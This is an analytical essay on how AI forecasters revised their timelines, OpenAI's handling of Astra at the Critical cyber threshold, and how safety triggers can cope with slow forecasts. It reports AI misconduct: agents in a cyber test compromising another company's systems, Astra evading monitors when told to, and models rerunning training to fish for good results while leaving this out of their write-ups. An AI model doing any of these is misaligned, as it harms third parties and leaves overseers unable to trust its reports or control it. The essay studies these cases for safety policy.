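OpenAI moved through the cyber levels much faster. In February 2026, it first deployed a model that it treated as High, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. On September 1, it declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

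Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The first criterion was harder to meet in 2023, when OpenAI required such exploits "across all software projects". The revision made OpenAI somewhat more likely to declare a model Critical early, so the new wording may explain a small part of the apparent speed in reaching the threshold.

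OpenAI was less prepared for this threshold than for biology. Its 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, with Astra possibly over the threshold, the company was still only planning the update, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

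OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security controls, and continued smaller-scale training that did. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28. Whether this satisfied the 2025 rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and on whether the controls announced on August 7 were specific enough. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, failing to rule out a threshold counted as reaching it.

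OpenAI's internal safeguards were late. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, so the agents were running on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The incident, not a forecast, prompted OpenAI's two-week pause in training.

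The safeguards for release are harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities and judged the remaining risk low enough for release. It was relying partly on monitoring, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

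In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so, and the institute had first seen a model beat its small, weakly defended test network only in April. The institute had switched the models' safeguards off, the simulated company network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so a real attack would probably have been harder. The institute still thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

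This result supports OpenAI's estimate of what the models can do, but it is little evidence about the protections, which were off during the test. OpenAI's delays that summer are also relevant to Anthropic's argument about pausing. OpenAI delayed parts of its work for several weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and still released one of the strongest models of the year. This suggests that a leading company can pause briefly and stay competitive. Building defences against the most capable states would take much longer, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks the highest level of security isn't yet possible.

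## Whether the revisions came late, and in which direction

If forecasters usually expect AI to improve more slowly than it does, anyone who plans around their forecasts will be unprepared. To tell whether forecasters make this mistake, we need to know in which direction they revised their forecasts, how soon after new evidence they did so, and how the forecasts turned out. The public record is made up of essays, published models, surveys and company documents, so it leaves out any forecast that a company changed in private.

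### Twelve revisions compared

The delay in the last column runs from when the main evidence became public to when the forecaster published the revision.

| Forecaster and date of revision | Milestone | Old and new date | Direction | Main trigger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, August 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2050 → about 2040 | Earlier | Rethinking, and a lower bar | No single event |
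| Surveyed AI researchers, 2023 | AI better than people at every task | 2060 → 2047 | Earlier | Probably ChatGPT | About a year |
| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | AGI | 2027 → 2028 | Later | A colleague's argument, and slower pretraining | Unclear |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 2030 → early 2032 | Later | A rebuilt model | Six months after detailed criticism of the old one |
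| METR, January 2026 | Doubling time of time horizons | 7 months → about 4 | Faster | New models and longer tasks | About ten months |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 → 2028 or early 2029 | Later, or unchanged | None given | – |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | Earlier | METR's new data and Claude Opus 4.6 | Two to three months |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 → 2027 | Earlier | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Five days |
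| Anthropic, November 2026 | AI doubles the pace of research | "Not yet" → threshold met | Earlier | Models it expects to build | Evidence is private |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence, later AI as good as top experts | 2033 or later → by 2030 | Earlier | METR's assessment, and mathematics | Eight days, and two months |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | 2031 → about 2028 | Earlier | Probably METR's assessment | Two weeks at most |
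| Erdil, November 2026 | Replacing remote workers, later full automation | About 2045 → 2040 | Earlier | Not stated | – |

Nine of the twelve revisions were towards faster progress and two towards slower. Forecasters tended to move their dates earlier after an event or a new measurement, and later after finding fault with their own reasoning. This may be because a breakthrough happens on a particular day, while slow progress produces no announcement, so a forecaster may notice it only when rebuilding a model. Greenblatt was an exception, revising towards slower progress in August 2025 after an expected jump in ability failed to appear.

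Most of these forecasters responded within weeks or a few months once somebody published a number. Much of the delay came before publication. According to METR's analysis, Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, thirteen months before the wave of revisions. Nobody could have been sure of the speedup at the time, because a change in trend is hard to detect until several more models have come out. By August 2026 Anthropic had an estimate of just under a doubling but left it out of its public report.

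Most forecasters also missed a public warning. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz concludes that anyone who needed a major revision in November had made a mistake earlier.

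Some of the November revision should have come in September. Forecasters had good reason to trust METR's eleven-week examination more than a company's description of itself, but Anthropic's figure was still evidence, and in August Kokotajlo had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%.

METR's revision appears ten months late partly because people mostly quoted its long-run rate of seven months. METR published that rate in 2025 alongside a faster one for recent models.

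### Revisions that share their evidence

Five of the nine revisions towards faster progress, including METR's own, depended at least partly on METR's work. Many other people rely on the same measurements. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer cited in Transformer, wrote in 2025 that many people first met the argument for AI's importance through METR's benchmark. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report and notes that other experts build their forecasts on the chart.

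When forecasters rely on the same evidence, readers gain less by consulting more of them. Suppose each forecaster's date is typically wrong by two years. If their errors are independent, the average of five forecasts is typically wrong by about 0.9 years, and the average of a hundred by 0.2. If half the variance in each error comes from a shared source, the average of five is typically wrong by about 1.5 years, and the average of a hundred by 1.4.

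Four of the revisions in the table from November 2026 were at least partly about METR's assessment or the same acceleration at Anthropic, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They were all somewhat late for the same reason if METR's estimate is right, and they all went too far if the estimate is too high.

### Do past revisions predict the next one?

Economists have a test for whether forecasters revise too little at a time. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) calls a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available at the time. If a forecaster cuts her estimate of next year's economic growth by half a point, and can already tell that she will probably cut it again next month, she should make both cuts now. Earlier revisions in a series of efficient forecasts of the same event therefore don't help predict later ones.

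William Nordhaus applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, he found a positive correlation between revisions, meaning that each revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before. The forecasters were revising in the right direction but by too little each time.

Few AI forecasters have revised the same forecast often enough to test this. The AI Futures Project has published a history of Lifland's median dates for AGI, starting with his 2021 estimate of 2060.

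| Revision | New median | Change | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | 10 years earlier | Underestimated scores on the MATH and MMLU tests |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 12 years earlier | Not sure; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's 2022 revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 3 years earlier | Partly spending time with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 3 years earlier | Early results from a new model, and RE-Bench scores |
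| April 2025 | 2031 | 1 year earlier | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 2 years later | Corrections to the model, and METR's trial with programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2 years later | Early results from the next model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 1.5 years earlier | METR's new data |

Of Lifland's seven revisions after the first, five continued in the direction of the previous one and two reversed it. If continuing and reversing were equally likely, five or more of the seven would continue 23% of the time, so the result could easily be chance.

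Kokotajlo's medians moved earlier four times between 2020 and 2022, later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier again in April 2026. After the first revision, six of the eight others therefore went in the same direction as the one before. If either direction were equally likely each time, there would be a 14% chance of at least six matches. Combining the two records gives 11 matches out of 15, and a probability of 6%. But the records are not independent, because Kokotajlo's first move to a later date came mainly from an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed. Also, one of Kokotajlo's early dates was for a "point of no return" instead of AGI.

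Even an efficient forecaster may revise in the same direction as the previous revision more than half the time. A median date moves later as time passes without AGI, which alone can produce a run of later dates. Forecasters may also expect many small revisions in one direction and a few large ones in the other. For example, a forecaster with a 3 in 4 chance of moving later each time will repeat the previous direction 62.5% of the time, or about nine times in 15.

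Settling the matter would take a much longer record. If a forecaster had a 70% chance of revising in the same direction as the previous time, we would need nearly 40 pairs of revisions for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. At four revisions a year, that would take more than nine years. Nordhaus and Durlauf had about 1,200 adjustments in their earlier study of economic forecasters.

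So far as the two records show anything, they suggest that forecasters reacted too slowly to news in both directions, which is different from always expecting too little of AI. A forecaster who underreacts will give dates that are too late after news of rapid progress and too early after news of a slowdown.

### Why forecasters might lag

In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) found that the forecasters they studied were slow to process new information. Their revisions also fitted a dislike of large, rapid changes, which can make a forecaster look inconsistent. Nordhaus and Durlauf also saw possible signs that forecasters moved towards a consensus.

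Lifland's history contains hints of the first and third. He thinks his January 2024 revision may have come partly from further digesting Cotra's, published 17 months earlier. In 2021 he had discounted the views of people working on AI safety because he thought the field attracts people who expect advanced AI soon. Three years later, being around such people helped move his own date. Learning from well-informed colleagues is sensible, but a forecaster who waits for them to change their minds will revise at least as late as they do.

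Deference to other forecasters can delay a revision. In his August 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo assumed slower growth in AI's benefit to programmers than Anthropic's surveys implied, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt also assumed slower growth. In January he had also held back part of a revision until he understood some private information better.

Other forecasters had a reason to expect a slowdown. The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. That mechanism was plausible, and the slowdown could still come in 2027. But in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still found tenfold annual growth, so anyone who assumed a slowdown in 2026 would have forecast too little growth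 for that year.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Ranking the groups by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by optimism, as we should expect over a period of fast progress. If AI had stalled in mid-2025, the company leaders would probably have come last and the superforecasters near the top, so the result doesn't show that leaders are better forecasters in general. It agrees with the 2022 tournament, where experts also beat superforecasters on AI. But in AI Digest's survey about 2025, the more optimistic respondents did no better than the rest.

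Todd's own forecasts were mostly more optimistic than average and still too slow. A March 2025 essay by Todd gave several figures for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. About three were on track in October, and three or four were too low. Todd then made formal forecasts in August 2025 as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
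|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track, in Todd's judgement |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | About $115 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 |

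The first two were clear misses. Todd counts the other three as falling within the stated ranges of uncertainty, though the revenue forecast may prove too high. Todd had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027, and had thought there might be a larger gap between solving FrontierMath's problems, which have known answers, and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the mathematical progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

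Todd identifies two mistakes behind the slow forecasts. One was often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one seen since 2024, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress would continue. For the time horizon in November 2026, the old trend implied about 7 hours and the new one 32 hours. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 15 hours, but METR found horizons of up to 27 hours.

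Choosing the middle was arguably reasonable. If the two trends looked equally likely, 15 hours was a fair median, and it would have been too high if the old trend had returned. But nearly every forecast made in early 2025 depended on whether the faster trend would continue. When it did, forecasts for mathematics, programming and task length all turned out too low. Counting these as separate misses would overstate how biased the forecasters were. Todd also admits giving too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate further.

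The other mistake was to expect a test score to keep rising by the same number of points when it was growing exponentially. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months and the trend holds, it will later rise from 10% to 20% in six months. A forecaster who expects another two-point rise will predict 12%. Assuming steady doubling works for low scores but fails for high ones, since a score of 60% cannot double. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

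### Benchmarks, research and the economy

Todd underestimated progress mostly on benchmarks and mathematics. On other measures, forecasters have often expected too much progress or been about right.

Research speed is the hardest of these to judge. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged AI's effect on research to be well behind its 2027 scenario, but by November it judged the effect to be five months ahead. Some of that change reflects better evidence about the past rather than a sudden jump in what AI could do.

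AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone, and forecasts of full automation could still prove too early. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen SDPO, each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to improve on a strong existing method without using the internet.

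Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. Assessed generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seemed to have got that by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

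GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper, got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad experiments. Owen and Bye infer that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

This is a single, demanding task. Epoch compared the models with a human method that had succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably achieve less. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Still, a second test had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing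 power, and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These tests are compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, because Anthropic's researchers can choose the ideas, catch misleading results and leave the engineering to AI. But the tests suggest that a high score on clean, checkable tasks doesn't prove that AI can manage without those researchers. So does Hong's test of AI on Epoch's own work, in which no model met the standard for employees.

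Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, but some company leaders expected more. Sam Altman has admitted that he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs, according to Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going*. The biggest error Lifland and colleagues found in *AI 2027* was in how much the public would care about AI. They had expected much more concern than the survey they used has recorded, though they now doubt that the survey was the best measure.

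Forecasters did underestimate revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, because Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

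A forecast that extends the growth rate of AI companies' combined revenue can be too low even if no company speeds up, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic's at $0.9 billion. If OpenAI's revenue then grows 3.5-fold each year and Anthropic's grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second.

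### Which forecasts get written up and scored

Forecasters have more reason to write about a changed forecast than an unchanged one, and journalists have more reason to report it. The table of revisions therefore cannot show what share of all forecasters revised their dates, or how many saw METR's assessment and left theirs unchanged.

Distant forecasts add another bias, because so far they can only have turned out too late, not too early. Suppose that in 2016 a well-calibrated forecaster gave each of ten milestones a median date of 2040 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2026. About two should have arrived by now, 14 years before their median date, and none of the other eight could count as overdue until after 2040. A reviewer who graded only the milestones that AI had reached would conclude that her forecasts were far too late, even though she expected about two of the ten to arrive by 2026.

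One of the most striking misses was AI researchers' 2016 median forecast of 2066 for proving publishable theorems, which AI did 40 years early. But if their forecasts for other distant milestones were too early, we can't know that yet, because the forecast dates haven't passed. Alexander, who graded both early and overdue milestones, judged the 2016 survey "just right" overall.

Forecasts with a near deadline are a fairer test, because they can be scored whether or not the event happens. The superforecasters of 2021 and 2022 and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel all underestimated progress on such questions. Forecasts in the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI scored were close, but were too low more often than too high. So short-term forecasts of benchmark scores have tended to underestimate progress since 2021, even without the bias from distant dates. No comparable set of scored forecasts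 exists for when AI will automate research or match the best human experts at everything.

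## What a safety commitment can do when forecasts run slow

A company that underestimates the pace of AI progress will start building its safeguards too late. Better forecasts would help, but the company can also change its rule for when to start, so that an error in the forecast does less damage. A made-up example shows the advantages and drawbacks of several such rules. The example's arithmetic and the compromises it suggests are illustrative, not anyone's published policy. The proposals about who should decide come from essays, outside reviews and company statements.

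### A safeguard that comes 15 months late

Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a safeguard, and models become dangerous without it when their time horizon reaches 32 hours. The best models are at one hour, so they are five doublings away. The company forecasts one doubling every seven months, which was METR's long-run estimate in March 2025. It therefore expects models to reach 32 hours at month 35 and plans to start building the safeguard at month 23.

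If horizons actually double every four months, models become dangerous at month 20, before the company has started work on the safeguard. The safeguard is ready at month 35, 15 months late, because each of the five doublings came three months sooner than forecast.

### Planning for an early date

The company could plan for an early percentile of its forecast instead of the median. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of danger. If that date is month 20, work starts at month 8 and finishes just in time.

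The best percentile to plan for depends on how harmful it is to be late compared with being early. Suppose each month without a needed safeguard does nine times as much harm as each month of having it too soon. At the 10th percentile, finishing a month earlier has a 90% chance of adding one unit of harm and a 10% chance of preventing nine, so the expected harm is the same either way. If lateness were 99 times as bad, the company should plan for the 1st percentile.

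Planning for an early percentile of a forecast helps only if the forecast's range is wide enough. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time in 2025 ran from 166 to 240 days. A company that planned for a 166-day doubling time would have expected the danger at about month 27, and its safeguard would still have been seven months late. The interval covered uncertainty about the long-run trend, but not the chance that the trend would change.

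The rule also produces many false alarms by design. If the median forecast of month 35 turns out to be right, the safeguard is ready 15 months early. A company that prepares this way for ten separate dangers should expect about nine of its safeguards to be early, and its managers may conclude that the safety team exaggerates.

### Correcting for past errors

The company can also shorten every forecast in proportion to past errors. Some people in the industry seem to need such a correction. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, Stephanie Chan of Google comments that rapid progress keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". If earlier forecasts assumed a doubling every seven months but it actually took four, the company can multiply its expected wait by 4/7. The forecast then moves from month 35 to month 20, and the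 safeguard is on time.

The correction works perfectly here because the example assumes that the next error will match the last one. In the real record, the correction differs by group and subject. Expert panels predicted much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, company leaders predicted slightly faster progress overall than occurred, and Cotra's January 2026 median for time horizons was nearly right.

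Forecasters may also have already corrected their forecasts. If the company now forecasts four months per doubling and someone applies the old correction again, the doubling time becomes 2.3 months and the danger seems less than a year away. The company would drop other work to start at once, and finish eight months early. After the revisions of November 2026, someone using a correction based on forecasts from 2021 to 2025 could easily make this mistake. Forecasters who know that a manager will shorten their dates may lengthen them to compensate.

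### Starting at a measured level of capability

A company can also start work when its models reach a set level, whatever the date. To choose the level, it takes the fastest doubling time it finds credible, *d*, and works backwards from the danger:

starting level = 32 hours ÷ 2^(12/*d*).

With a *d* of 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, work starts at about 3.2 hours. The table shows the results for different true rates.

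| True doubling time | Models reach 3.2 hours | Safeguard ready | Models reach 32 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Month 11.7 | Month 23.7 | Month 35 | 11.3 months early |
| 4 months | Month 6.7 | Month 18.7 | Month 20 | 1.3 months early |
| 3.6 months | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 18 | On time |
| 3 months | Month 5 | Month 17 | Month 15 | 2 months late |

The company still needs a forecast, but only for the 12 months it takes to build the safeguard. Even with the mistaken seven-month rate, the company would start work at 9.8 hours under the formula, and the safeguard would be about five months late instead of 15.

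The 3.6-month estimate relies on hindsight, since nobody had it in March 2025. The faster rate available in 2025, based on models from 2024 alone, was 143 days. A company that used it would have started at about 5.5 hours and finished less than two months late. Using the 143-day rate is a fairer test of the method and still removes most of the delay.

The trigger depends on regular testing. If the company tests every three months, it won't notice that its models have passed 3.2 hours until month 9, and the safeguard will be a month late. To allow for the gap between tests, the company can add three months to the lead time in the formula, which lowers the starting level to 1.8 hours.

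More frequent testing would also help a company that relies on dates. At month 6 the models' horizon is 2.8 hours, compared with a forecast of 1.8. If the company switches to a four-month doubling time at that point, it has two months left before it must start. But METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from about half the estimate to 1.8 times it. An interval of that width around 2.8 hours would include 1.8, so the company might reasonably keep its old forecast. More tests also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly setting off the trigger, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 tests is 46%.

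No trigger helps much with the safeguards that take longest to build. With a three-year lead time, the formula would give a starting level of just under two minutes, which GPT-4 had passed by March 2023. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic described a real example. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, but he saw no plausible way to build defences against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing or nearly pausing.

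### When tests can't settle the question

A trigger based on a measurement works only if the measurement is clearly above or below it. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The 3.2-hour trigger falls well inside that interval.

Suppose every measurement in the example had a proportionally similar interval. A company that waited until it was confident of being above 3.2 hours would start when its estimate reached 8.4 hours, at month 12.3, and the safeguard would be more than four months late. A company that started as soon as it could not rule out 3.2 hours would start at an estimate of 45 minutes, before the example begins. The same data and threshold give starting dates 14 months apart, depending on whether the company needs proof of danger to start or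 proof of safety to keep waiting.

METR's estimate for Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold also included values above and below it, and Cotra considered the threshold crossed a few days before Anthropic did.

Tests can also become too easy. By May 2026 METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable, so a company that waited for a measured 32 hours might have waited for a result that no test could produce. This is another reason to set the trigger well below the dangerous level, where the tests still work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's security-minded reading of the company's document, reports that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. In May, METR (2026) had recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which would help fill the gap left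 by those tests but are harder to turn into a single number.

The measured horizons may themselves be wrong. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. If true horizons in the example were 2.3 times the measured ones, work would start when the true horizon was 7.3 hours and finish about three and a half months late. This error matters if the company based its danger threshold on real-world evidence, such as how long an expert needs to carry out an attack. It would cancel out if the company had set the threshold using the same test, for example by observing what models with a given score could do.

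Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a trigger set at three minutes for a danger expected at 30 minutes would have given much less warning than the doubling time suggested. The example runs from one hour to 32 hours, where a constant doubling time is easier to defend.

### What false alarms cost

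Starting early would have greater drawbacks if benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons in OpenAI's data on its own work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if both horizons doubled every four months. If the danger in the example required AI to do real work like that in OpenAI's data, it would then arrive around month 40, and the safeguard would be ready more than 21 months early.

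Some dangers don't depend on messy work, though. An AI trying to break into a computer network gets clear feedback on whether it succeeded, so benchmark tasks may be a better guide to cyberattacks than to research. A company could reasonably set a later trigger for one danger than for another.

A company that starts early also has to guess what the danger will be. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard led it to concentrate on protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that it neglected many small, ordinary improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. A company can also track the wrong threats. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped its references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a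 formal threshold. About six months later, OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

Finishing a safeguard on time may not be enough, because it may have undetected faults. According to the same blogger's account of the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Finishing a safeguard 1.3 months early, as in the example, leaves little time to discover such a fault.

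Splitting the work into stages would reduce the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the first three months are cheap design work and the other nine are expensive building work. The company could start designing when horizons reach 3.2 hours but wait until they reach 5.7 hours to build. If horizons doubled every four months, the safeguard would be ready at month 19, still in time. If they doubled only every seven months, building would start at month 17.5, about three months later than if it had directly followed the design work.

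False alarms also put pressure on the people who apply the rule. Karnofsky says he felt strong pressure under Anthropic's old policy to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. A trigger that only starts work should create less of this pressure than one that stops a release, because a false alarm would waste only a team's time.

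### Outside review and scored forecasts

Companies currently set most of their own thresholds and judge their own results. Williams and Freund say Anthropic is "grading its own homework". Anthropic's February policy required an independent party to review a risk report only if the model was highly capable and the company had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic argued that no established organisations existed to do more reviews. Williams and Freund replied that promising to work with such organisations would help create them.

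Anthropic has since gone further than its policy required. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its results. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Other companies have at least tried outside review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

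Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. METR had far better access in November, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

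Voluntary reports can still be frank. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the August document but came to welcome it because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it could have withheld. His approval assumed that the company had not left out the worst, and only a reviewer with access to the private version, such as METR, could check that.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk mainly about verifying companies' claims, since most are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy useful practices, and independent scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could draw their own conclusions. Readers could also tell which evaluators were too friendly to the companies they examined.

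Her essay concerns evidence about losing control of AI, but the same reasoning supports publishing forecasts that outsiders can score. Each quarter, a company could give the probability that its best model will pass certain capability levels within six months. If it gave 20 such events a 10% chance each and was well calibrated, about two should happen. The chance of six or more would be only about 1% if the events were independent. AI milestones tend to arrive together, so six would be weaker evidence of poor calibration than if they were independent, but outsiders would still learn about the company's errors within a few years.

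Companies would have reasons to resist publishing forecasts, which reveal product plans and, in Anthropic's case, could move its share price. A company could instead give sealed forecasts to an evaluator, who would publish them a year later. A company would also have a reason to forecast low if a high forecast obliged it to build something expensive, and its bad score would arrive only after the damage was done. It would therefore be safer to score forecasts but base the obligation to build on measurements.

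Outside review also takes time. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report in May, and a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 68% in three months. If a company had to wait for a reviewer's agreement before starting work on a safeguard, the review would add to the lead time. Review would cause less delay if it applied to decisions *not* to start.

### Burden of proof, pauses and judgement

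When measurements are uncertain, a safety commitment can require the developer to show that a model is safe. Anthropic once promised that if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced this promise with a recommendation that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" at the policy's new research threshold.

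A strict burden of proof might stop harmless models for a long time. Karnofsky gives the example of biological weapons, where Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more powerful. Developers might therefore fail to meet the burden of proof most of the time, which would make it close to a pause by default. Supporters of a strict burden of proof should expect this outcome, though it may be the right one for the worst dangers.

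If a safeguard is late, the company can still slow development. Suppose it tests only once a year and finds at month 12 that its models have reached a time horizon of eight hours. At the current pace, they will reach the dangerous level of 32 hours in eight months, but the safeguard needs 12. The company could stop development for four months, or slow it so that horizons double every six months instead of four. Either way, its models would reach 32 hours at month 24, when the safeguard is ready.

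Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, favours slowing down over stopping. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried in September that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If defences against that take a year to build, his forecast implies that work on them can't wait for a trigger.

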